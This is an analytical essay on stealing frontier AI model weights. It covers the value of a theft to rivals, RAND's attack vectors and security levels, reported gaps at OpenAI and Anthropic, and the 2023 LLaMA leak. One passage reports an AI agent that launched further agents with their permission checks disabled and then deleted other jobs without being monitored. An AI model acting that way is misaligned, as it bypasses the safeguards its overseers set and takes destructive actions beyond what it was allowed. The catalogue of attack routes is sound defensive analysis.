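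The market for open-weight models looks roughly as Teece would predict. Krikorian reports that they account for about a third of the world's AI use but 4% of the revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* draws on the same Mozilla research but puts their share of use at 20%, so the one-third figure is uncertain. Publishing the weights lets many hosts compete to sell the same model. The low revenue may also reflect the simpler tasks people give to open models.

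### A criminal group, a company and a state

A criminal group needs little besides the weights and a few rented chips, because it doesn't have to win customers. Even Lambda's slow setup produced 298 output tokens a second, enough to write the 690 million tokens of the Bun port in about 27 days, or longer if the agents had a lot of code to read. But most criminals have little reason to steal weights when they can download Kimi K3 and strip out its refusals. Stealing the best closed model would gain them only the abilities Kimi K3 lacks.

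For a mid-sized company, the question is usually whether running its own copy is cheaper than paying for access. Each question in the million-user example costs 3.9 cents at Moonshot's list price. Renting eight B300s is cheaper only above about 11,000 such questions a day, or 22 for each employee of a 500-person firm. Northflank, a hosting company, says Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for production, which would raise the threshold to about 89,000. Neither threshold includes staff costs. A company that runs coding agents all day could easily pass the threshold, and one with confidential data might pay extra to keep that data on its own machines. A company with a reputation to protect would probably avoid stolen weights.

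A major state can make the most use of a copied model. It has engineers to write the serving software, and at CoreWeave's speed a few thousand chips would serve several million officials. It also has a strong reason to run the model itself, since a foreign developer could otherwise read its questions or cut it off. China may not need American chips for this. Huawei announced that its Ascend chips supported Kimi K3 on the day of release, according to *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026). A state with a copy still lacks the owner's next model and the know-how to train it.

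### Will cheaper computing remove the barrier?

The cost of running a model about as good as GPT-4 has fallen from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, according to a Mozilla finding reported by Business Standard (2026). That is a 50-fold drop, or about 3.7-fold a year. If the cost of Kimi K3's abilities fell as fast, $160,000 a year would become about $3,200 a year after three years.

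However, much of the drop probably comes from newer, smaller models that match older, larger ones. That doesn't shrink a file someone has already copied. Kimi K3 will still take up 1.56 terabytes in three years, and its holder's costs will fall only as chips get cheaper and serving software improves. The best models are also getting larger. Kimi K2.6, K3's predecessor, took up about 500 gigabytes, a third as much.

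Whether chips remain a barrier therefore depends on what the holder wants the model for. A gang that wants to find flaws in a hospital's software needs a certain level of ability, and reaching that level takes fewer chips every year. A company or state competing with the leading developer has to match models that keep getting larger, so its bill for chips may not fall.

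## Does power lie in the weights or in the capacity to train the next model?

A developer whose best model is copied still has the staff, chips and unpublished methods that produced it, and will use them to train a more capable successor. The copy's value to a rival therefore depends on how long the copied model stays near the frontier and whether it helps the rival train successors too. People who expect frontier AI to bring power disagree about which of a developer's assets brings it.

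### Weights, secrets or the organisation

RAND focuses on the weights, which it calls the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work. Its main reason is that the file combines the expensive parts of training, so a thief gets the benefit of the computing power, the data and the improvements in method all at once.

Its other reason is practical. Many employees need to know the architecture, but hardly anyone needs to read the whole weights file, so a company can put the file behind software that lets staff use the model without copying it. That is a good reason to protect the weights first, but it doesn't show that they are worth more than the methods used to train them. RAND also says that the architecture, training data and source code need protection.

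Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the answer changes over time. He thought the weights of 2024 weren't worth much to China, because having GPT-4 without knowing how it was trained would do little to help anyone build a better model. He worried more about algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to train a better model with the same computing power. He estimated that such knowledge cuts the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year, so the secrets American companies would accumulate before AI matched human researchers could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. By comparison, he thought American export controls on chips raised Chinese developers' costs perhaps threefold.

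Aschenbrenner expected the weights to become decisive once a model could do AI research by itself. China could then steal them, automate its own research even if it had been far behind, and erase the American lead.

Others think power lies with the organisation that can keep producing better models. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj lean towards this view when they compare training a model to a craft. OpenAI's use of computing in 2024 also fits it. Only about a tenth of the company's research computing was used for final training runs, and much of the rest produced know-how that someone who steals the weights doesn't get.

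Aschenbrenner considered a version of this argument, that American companies would stay just ahead even if their weights or secrets leaked because they would be faster in other ways. He thought it too risky to rely on. China might build data centres and power stations faster than the United States and take less care over safety, so equal models might be enough for it to win. He therefore accepted that the capacity to build matters a great deal, but worried that China might have more of it.

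### How long a frontier model stays on top

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score, suggests that models don't keep their lead for years, so a stolen copy may not be a lasting prize on its own. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023, and OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times by June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

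The organisations at the top changed less often than the models. Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, begins with o1-mini in September 2024, followed by o1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. In two of those four changes, OpenAI displaced its own model. Epoch AI also reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. A thief who took any of these models would soon have fallen behind, while the companies that could train successors stayed in contention. This is probably the best evidence that power lies in the capacity to train.

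Open-weight models have also caught up quickly with former leaders. When o1 was fully released in December 2024, its index score was 142.7. In July 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba published the weights of a version of Qwen3 that scored 145. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 reached 151.4 the following April. Someone who stole o1 or GPT-5 on its release day would therefore have been seven or eight months ahead of people who waited for an open-weight equivalent. The scores are uncertain by several points, so this estimate is rough. The lead also seems to be shorter now, as Epoch AI puts the average lag of the best open-weight models at four months since January 2026.

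The holder of an overtaken model loses only their advantage over others, because the model can still do everything it did before. For example, a gang that can use it to break into a certain kind of server can keep doing so until the owners fix the flaw.

### What one theft is worth

A simple mathematical model shows how the value of a stolen copy depends on the size of the leader's lead. It is only an illustration, and it assumes that the leader and the follower improve at the same constant rate and that the follower learns nothing from the copy that would help it train its own models. The first assumption is reasonable for recent years, because the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024.

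Suppose the leader is L months ahead when a rival steals its best model. The gap falls to zero, but the leader keeps improving while the copy doesn't, so after t months the gap is t months. The thief's own researchers, still L months behind, match the copied model after L months. From then on the gap stays at L months, as it would have been without the theft.

In month t, the theft has therefore narrowed the gap by L − t. Adding this up over the L months gives the total gain, G:

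G = ∫₀ᴸ (L − t) dt = L² / 2

On a graph, the thief's gain is the area of a triangle whose height and base both equal L, the lead in months. That area is L² / 2, where removing one month of lead for one month counts as 1. If the thief needs d months to get the copy running, it misses the first d months, when the copy is most valuable, and the gain falls to (L − d)² / 2.

Epoch AI gives realistic values for L. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

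| Lead in months (L) | Example | Gain from one theft | Gain if setting up takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A close rival | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | Smallest gap between Chinese and American models | 8 | 4.5 |
| 7 | Average gap | 24.5 | 18 |
| 12 | A one-year lead | 72 | 60.5 |
| 14 | Largest gap | 98 | 84.5 |

Tripling the lead from 4 to 12 months makes the theft nine times as valuable, because the thief closes a larger gap and keeps the benefit for longer. Theft is therefore most useful to a rival far behind the leader. A close rival has little reason to try, since its own next model will probably be as good by the time it has the stolen one working.

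A thief who can steal the weights repeatedly does much better. If they take a new copy every k months, and k is smaller than L, they are k/2 months behind on average. A thief who took a copy every two months would be one month behind on average without training anything. Access to the weights would then be a full substitute for the capacity to train, as long as the leader didn't notice and cut off that access.

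Stolen algorithmic secrets, unlike stolen weights, improve the thief's own training and so move every later model forward. If the secrets are worth s months of progress and the thief's researchers would have needed H months to find them unaided, the total gain is s × H. Aschenbrenner thinks better algorithms have contributed about as much to AI progress as more computing power. If the same is true of a lead of L months, all the leader's secrets together are worth L/2 months of progress. Stealing them gains L/2 × H, which equals the gain from stealing the weights, L²/2, when H equals L. With a seven-month lead, the secrets are worth more than the weights if a rival would need more than seven months to rediscover them, and less if they would spread sooner.

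Part of the disagreement between RAND and Aschenbrenner over emphasis is about how fast ideas spread. Aschenbrenner expected them to spread slowly because the leading companies had stopped publishing their advances. A thief also has to pay for a new training run before stolen ideas produce anything, but can use stolen weights at once.

Secrets may also be worth little to a thief without enough chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that new algorithms have cut the computing needed for pretraining, the main phase of training, by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scales but only 1.5 at small ones. The paper illustrates an extreme case with a formula in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Once A exceeds T,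 better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more chips. If this is even roughly right, stolen secrets are worth most to a state or company that already has a large data centre, and Aschenbrenner's factor of 10 to 100 is too high for anyone else.

### A theft in a forecast of 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, describes in detail what a theft of model weights might do. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In early 2026 OpenBrain's model Agent-1 makes its work on algorithms 50% faster, and China could increase its own research speed by nearly as much by stealing it. Chinese intelligence thinks it may get only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and tighten its security, so the leadership has to choose between taking Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model.

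In the AI 2027 scenario, China waits for a stronger model and steals Agent-2 from the US lab OpenBrain in February 2027. Agent-2 triples OpenBrain's pace of algorithmic progress, but the Chinese lab DeepCent needs about a month to get it running well on its mixture of older chips. OpenBrain has Agent-3 by March, so the stolen copy matches the frontier for a month at most.

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain by August and progressing at half its pace, mainly because China has about 10% of the world's AI computing power while OpenBrain alone has 20%. China's last spy at OpenBrain has passed on the design of Agent-3, but DeepCent has to train its own version.

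In the simple model, a follower six months behind would be six months behind again six months after the theft. DeepCent does better, partly because Agent-2 does research for it, but the two-month figure understates how far behind it is. In August, OpenBrain's models multiply its research progress by 25, while DeepCent's multiply its own by 10. At 25 times the ordinary speed, two months contain about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress. The lead in months is therefore a poor measure once AI is doing the research, because a follower can cut that lead while falling further behind in capability.

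The story's numbers are guesses, as Kokotajlo and colleagues say of much of their forecast, and the outcome follows from the computing shares and research multipliers they chose. If DeepCent had as many chips as OpenBrain, most of the stated reason for its slower pace would disappear. Still, the story's reasoning partly supports each side of the dispute. DeepCent catches up at once with the file and learns from the secrets what to build next, but it still falls behind for lack of chips.

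Such a theft may hurt the leader's closest competitors more than the leader. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario by AI Futures Project, the publisher of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is only about a month ahead of other American companies when DeepCent, more than six months behind, steals Agent-2. By the formula above, the theft is worth at least 18 to DeepCent but would have been worth 0.5 to one of the American rivals. It would also put DeepCent ahead of those rivals until they finished their next models.

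### When the weights can do the research

The simple model assumed that the copy doesn't help its holder train anything. This is already not quite true, since the holder can train a smaller model on the copy's answers, a technique called distillation. The assumption would be badly wrong if models did most AI research, because the copy would then be part of the capacity to train successors.

The result changes if the stolen model speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, so Agent-1, which speeds up algorithmic work by 50%, speeds up overall progress by about 25%. If only the leader has Agent-1, a follower seven months behind loses another month every four months. If the follower steals it and has enough chips to use it as the leader does, the two improve at the same pace. The follower's gain from the theft still shrinks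 at first, as in the simple model, to about 1.4 months after five and a half months. It then grows, and after two years the follower is six months ahead of where it would have been without the theft.

This assumption favors the thief, because the leader's later models would presumably speed up research more than the stolen one does, as they do in *AI 2027*. But it explains why Aschenbrenner regarded the theft of an automated researcher as a different kind of event from the theft of GPT-4.

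People disagree about whether any current model is close to that. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude leads only 26% of the company's AI research, so anyone who stole its weights would get a very useful assistant but would still need experienced researchers to direct it.

OpenAI's researchers also use their models much more than they used to. Willison (2026) describes a company chart on which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research computing that goes to running models for coding grew 100-fold in six months. This spending shows that researchers find the models worth paying for, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. A thief who copied the weights would also have to pay for the computing to run them, and at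 $600 a day, that comes to about $150,000 per researcher over 250 working days.

Direct tests of research ability give mixed results. Anthropic compared the choices that Claude and human researchers made about what to do next in AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models of 2025. The Decoder describes a less favorable result from METR, whose test used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Over 82 steps, contestants had made the training 33 times faster, with each 1% gain taking roughly 16 hours of human work. METR gave six AI models the March 2026 version, which was already very fast, and a budget of up to $10,000, but they made only small improvements. Finding a further 1% gain in a method that people have already improved 78 times is hard,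 so the result is weak evidence of how the models would do on newer problems.

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether these gains are strong enough to feed on themselves. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in the number of researchers or chips. It depends on a loop in which better models do more research, the research makes training more efficient, and more efficient training produces better models. They multiply the strengths of the three links:

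(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

If the product of the three links is above 1, each round of improvement sets off a larger one. The estimate uses 1 for the return to research, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. It uses 6.5 for the effect of efficiency on capability, based on the past relation between computing power and scores on Epoch AI's index. The middle link, the effect of capability on research productivity, must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. A model that scores one point higher on the index must therefore make research about 15% more productive. At 14 points a year, the frontier gains a point roughly every 26 days.

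Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point actually raises productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. Over that period, Anthropic's staff came to report that Claude made them four times as productive, and a 9% gain compounded over 16 points gives a factor of four. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain per point below 9%.

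With 9%, the three links multiply to about 0.56. A 1% gain in efficiency would then lead to a further gain of about 0.56%, then another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. So in 2026 better models probably speed up research without starting a runaway. A stolen copy would therefore be a helpful research tool but a poor replacement for chips, staff and know-how. The estimate supports the view that power lies in the capacity to train, at least for now.

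The estimate is rough because it treats the return as constant over 15 months, although Cunningham and colleagues think it is rising, and because nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on running models for research. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors list reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and of computing power for experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They add that people use the term "recursive self-improvement" for anything from the slightest feedback to research with no human involvement, so a company can claim it has begun while an expert denies it, and both can be right by their own definitions.

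If the product did pass 1, the weights of the leading model would be worth far more, as Aschenbrenner expected. The leader would also have more to lose, because even a small difference in technical skill between developers could then become a large difference in capability and power, as Cunningham and colleagues warn. A copy would let a follower start its own acceleration, but the follower would still need chips for experiments. If more or better AI researchers can't replace those experiments, computing power would limit the follower's speed, as it does in *AI 2027*.

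A developer may not be able to tell when that point arrives. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold, a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In its model, a developer can pass the threshold before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can also be fast without passing it. The straight line on Epoch AI's index therefore can't show whether a developer has passed the threshold. Better evidence would be how fully each improvement carries over into the next model and how long each development cycle takes, which developers can measure much better than outsiders.

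## How well are frontier weights protected?

Stolen weights are most useful to a rival far behind the leader, and states with intelligence services are the rivals best equipped to steal them. OpenAI and Anthropic can probably keep most criminals away from their weights, but outside assessments of both companies, and Anthropic's own account of its defences, suggest that neither could reliably stop a determined operation by a country like China.

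### One file in thousands of places

Model weights are hard to protect because people have to use them. RAND lists five settings in which a developer must protect weights: during training, while researchers experiment on the finished model, while the company's own staff use it, while customers query it, and wherever another organisation runs a copy on its own premises. Customers expect answers at any hour, so a developer can't disconnect the machines that serve them.

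Those machines hold many copies. OpenAI has about 4,800 racks of inference chips, and each rack needs one copy. Many of the copies sit in rented data centres that Microsoft, Amazon or Google controls. An outside critique, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that this undercuts Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage teams, because the cloud companies could have such teams too. The argument doesn't depend on any of them having misbehaved.

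Researchers also need access to the weights. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who work on protecting AI from the most capable states. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) said that some developers' staff still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected the practice to fade.

Because the weights file is large, limiting how fast data can leave a developer's systems can slow a theft. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes such limits on the computing environments that hold its weights. A rack running Kimi K2.6 produces 400,000 tokens a second, which is 1.6 megabytes of text at roughly four bytes a token. If the developer capped the rack's outgoing line at that speed, the 500-gigabyte file would take at least 3.6 days to get out, even if the line carried nothing else. But 4,800 racks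 together send 7.7 gigabytes of text a second, and a line that fast could carry the file in about a minute. So a cap protects the weights only if the developer applies it to small groups of machines.

The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful with almost no downside, while others thought the limits would fail to stop theft and would badly disrupt normal work.

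### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND's 2024 study, by Sella Nevo and five colleagues, is still the usual benchmark for weight security. They interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get closer to the weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these in real attacks on other kinds of targets.

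| Category | Vectors | What the attacker exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Flaws in software |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Employees' passwords and logins |
| Undermining access control | 4 | The system that checks who may enter |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Wrong settings and forgotten, less secure copies |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | AI software, or the model's own answers |
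| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Signals and connections that the defender thought were sealed off |
| Physical access | 7 | Buildings and machines, up to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Suppliers of equipment, code and services |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Employees, through bribery, extortion or planted recruits |

Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company with flawless software can still have its weights stolen if someone with access takes a bribe. The experts broadly agreed that insiders were a major risk.

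RAND then sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines a security level to match each class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Encrypted weights, kept only on servers; outside reviews | Not specified |
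| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that resists copying | 2 |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storage | 8 |

The experts also helped score how feasible each attack is for each class of attacker. For example, RAND (2024) estimates that an amateur has a less than 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while a top state has a more than 80% chance. These figures are for a single operation against a target with only SL1 protection. Success means getting closer to the weights, and reaching them may take several more steps.

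Suppose an attacker gets through any one layer with probability q, and the layers fail independently. The chance of getting through n layers is then qⁿ. With q = 0.2, an attacker gets through two layers 4% of the time and four layers 0.16% of the time. With q = 0.8, the chance is 64% for two layers, 41% for four and 17% for eight. These values of q are invented but not absurd, with 0.8 representing a top state. The chance of a breach would be higher if the layers shared a weakness, such as one administrator who could switch off several of them.

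The experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on what it takes to stop the most capable states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and approaching a solid SL3, though a few might have started on SL4 and some were much further behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate, since companies don't publish their levels.

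The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters, whose account Daily Sabah carried, could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

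Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments. OpenAI told the newspaper that model security was a core priority and that it had many layers of protection, some of which use AI, according to newsit.gr's *OpenAI και Anthropic*. In these accounts, neither company disputes the rating.

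The report came two days after the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although US officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. If a company's models or research can help break codes, foreign intelligence services have another reason to steal them.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a guide to the 186-page document by the security blog rud.is, summarises the appendix on weights. Anthropic's current standard, ASL-3, covers criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It does not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet withstand those attackers.

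That scope was wider until 14 May 2025, when a revision of Anthropic's safety policy excluded both sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Before that, according to Anthropic, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections the same month, so it narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it. The company may simply have been realistic about what it could do, but the change shows that a developer can meet a commitment partly by redefining it. The third version of the policy, from February 2026, recommends stronger protections for the industry. According to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it recommends that developers protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and it names SL4.

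The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, hardware security keys, and hourly re-authentication for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them. This is sensible because the caveats could help an attacker, but it prevents outsiders from judging how effective the controls are.

Anthropic expects the gap to become harder to close for three reasons. Its weights will sit with more computing providers, some with weaker security than others. AI is making attackers more capable faster than defenders are improving. As developers make it harder to learn from a model through ordinary access, stealing its weights becomes more attractive.

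The same report describes two failures that didn't involve weights but are relevant to detection. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip. Anthropic closed the route the same day, after the contractors had been able to reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

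In the other failure, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and old instructions led it to start more agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic wasn't monitoring any of them and found out only when one deleted a large number of other jobs. The company thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no record to check. According to rud.is, Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass, though monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive clusters. Thiergart had argued a year earlier that developers should treat their own models as a new kind of insider threat.

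### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI employees raised security concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had warned company leaders and the board. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with competitors.

One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size once gave some protection because few people could make sense of it, but AI agents can now search it. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools.

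Outsiders have since shown that some of these worries were justified. In July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, then reached internal systems, including the repository. In late October another start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had got into Anthropic's internal Slack channels, where employees discussed sensitive model details. Reuters describes no access to weights in either case. But if three people can reach a frontier lab's internal systems with a commercial model, scores from 2024 may underestimate what small groups can do now.

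On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. The allegations are unproven, and his lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

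Like most of the weaknesses OpenAI's staff complained about, a recorder in a meeting room threatens plans and algorithmic secrets more than weights. In the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find that secrets are harder to guard than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. They suggest that a company might reasonably protect its weights at a higher security level than its secrets.

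OpenAI says the repository contains neither its weights nor the critical details of its models, that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that it now reviews internal tools regularly. In August an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources.

Some of the tightening dates from the summer of 2024, when OpenAI began limiting who could learn about new algorithms, according to a July 2025 Financial Times report described in Babel's *FT*. Staff on the project that became o1 had to check that a colleague was also on it before discussing it in shared offices. The company also kept much of its technology on isolated systems and blocked internet connections by default to protect its weights. These measures are consistent with the employees' complaints, since a company can guard its weights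 carefully and still be lax with its code.

### What SL4 and SL5 would take

RAND's SL4 no longer relies on ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Specialised hardware would handle every connection to the weights and limit how much data could leave. Chips would keep the weights encrypted even during use, a technique called confidential computing that wasn't ready for this in mid-2024. The company would vet its investors, test its employees' integrity and prioritise preventing leaks over its other goals.

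SL5 would put all weights except those serving customers on a network with no outside connection, and nobody could enter the room alone. Critical software and hardware would have to come from the company itself or from an extremely reliable supplier. If the service broke, engineers couldn't connect a laptop to the isolated network to find the fault. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart raised the more basic question of whether a developer could serve customers at SL5, which remains open.

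These measures slow research because researchers work by looking inside models, trying changes and talking to one another. Some of the experts consulted for the 2024 study insisted that weights can't be secure unless at most a few dozen people can access them, while others thought that limit unnecessary or unworkable. Rosen told the Financial Times that the restrictions would slow model improvement and carry a real economic cost, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security".

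Government security practices don't transfer easily to AI companies either. Thiergart says that the companies employ many foreign engineers they can't replace, that American security clearances take too long, and that strictly separating teams would reduce productivity too much. Few top engineers would move to a remote desert site to work beside the computers.

Still, difficulty only partly explains why the companies have fallen short of SL4. In May 2024 RAND named seven priorities, including keeping weights on fewer systems, giving fewer people access and running insider-threat programmes. It judged that companies could put all seven in place within a year. If the December 2026 ratings are right, the two best-known developers had not fully reached SL3 two and a half years after RAND named those priorities.

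### Who should pay for slower research?

The simple model of theft gives a rough idea of when a slowdown is worth accepting. Suppose better security slows the leader's progress by a share σ. Its lead then shrinks by σ months every month, and the total loss after T months is σT²/2. One theft by a rival L months behind costs the leader L²/2, so the two are equal when

T = L / √σ

With a seven-month lead and a 10% slowdown, T is about 22 months. On this estimate, the leader should accept the slowdown if it would otherwise suffer more than about one theft every 22 months. The estimate somewhat overstates the case for security, because the lost progress is permanent while a stolen copy goes out of date. The 10% figure is also a guess.

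A company may weigh security differently from its government. If its closest American competitor is one month behind and doesn't slow down, a 10% slowdown from security measures would erase the company's lead in ten months. If China stole the company's weights, the American lead over China would shrink, but the company would still be ahead of that competitor. Each company therefore has a reason to spend less on security than its country would like, even if all of them understand the risk.

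This is probably the best argument for a rule that applies to every developer at once. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom RAND consulted for its 2024 study, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, also wants a stronger government role, because secure data centres take years to build while models improve in months. According to Arnold, AI companies, their lobbyists and some policymakers argue instead that firms already have good reasons to protect themselves and that the United States should rely on innovating faster.

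Companies also need things only a government can provide. Rosen mentions classified assessments of what foreign intelligence services can do, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of the strictest measures may be out of reach without government involvement. Thiergart suggests that intelligence agencies test the companies' defences, and that the government offer companies that reach a given level of security cheaper power or exemptions from building rules. But government help does not guarantee security. RAND's examples of well-funded organisations that suffered severe breaches include several American intelligence agencies.

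### Defences and attempts

A security level describes a company's defences and the kind of attacker they should stop, but not how often the company is attacked. A company at SL2 that nobody targets may therefore keep its weights longer than one at SL4 that several states target. newmoney's *Financial Times* points out that the December ratings assess resilience and don't establish that anyone has stolen a model.

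The ratings are also less exact than they look. RAND offers its levels as guidelines, not a compliance test, and its experts disagreed about the details of SL3, so two careful assessors could rate the same company differently. An average can also hide a single serious weakness, such as an old copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server.

The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that frontier weights are secure, because the states most able to steal them would also be the most able to hide the theft. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of top state operations they knew of never became public, and most advanced intruders stay hidden for years.

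A company at SL3 can be at risk without being a top target. SL4 is the lowest level meant to stop the routine operations of leading state agencies, which RAND estimates they can carry out more than a hundred times a year. So stealing weights from a company at SL3 may not require one of the handful of top-priority operations that SL5 is meant to stop.

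## Have weights been stolen or leaked before, and what followed?

Model weights have leaked before, though no company has publicly confirmed that an intruder took the finished weights of a frontier model. In the two best-known cases, the leak seems to have started with someone who was allowed to have a copy.

### Meta's LLaMA, 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta reported that the 13-billion-weight model beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, on most tests. Researchers could apply for the weights under a licence that banned commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link on the anonymous message board 4chan that let anyone download the files. Meta sent takedown notices to some sites, but people were copying the files directly from one another's computers, so there was no central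 copy to delete.

Hobbyists, students and small companies gained most. Few of them could have paid for the roughly one million hours on Nvidia's A100 chips that it took to train the largest model. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that ran the smallest model on a laptop by storing each weight in four bits. Three days later, researchers at Stanford presented Alpaca, a version of that model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The fine-tuning used 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model and cost less than $600.

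The leak doesn't explain all of these derived models, since academic groups could get LLaMA from Meta legitimately. But it made the models useful to everyone else. For example, the university team behind Vicuna, another fine-tuned version, at first published only the differences between its weights and Meta's, to comply with Meta's licence. Anyone with the leaked file could add the differences to it and get a working chatbot.

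The LLaMA leak hardly changed which company was ahead. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and it was much stronger than anything people built on LLaMA. Meta wasn't selling LLaMA, so it lost little revenue, and it gained thousands of programmers who were writing tools for its models. An internal Google memo that leaked in May 2023 called Meta the clear winner for this reason.

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download and allowed commercial use, except by companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The leak probably encouraged this decision by showing how much outsiders would do with the weights, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Meta had already published the weights of several smaller models in 2022.

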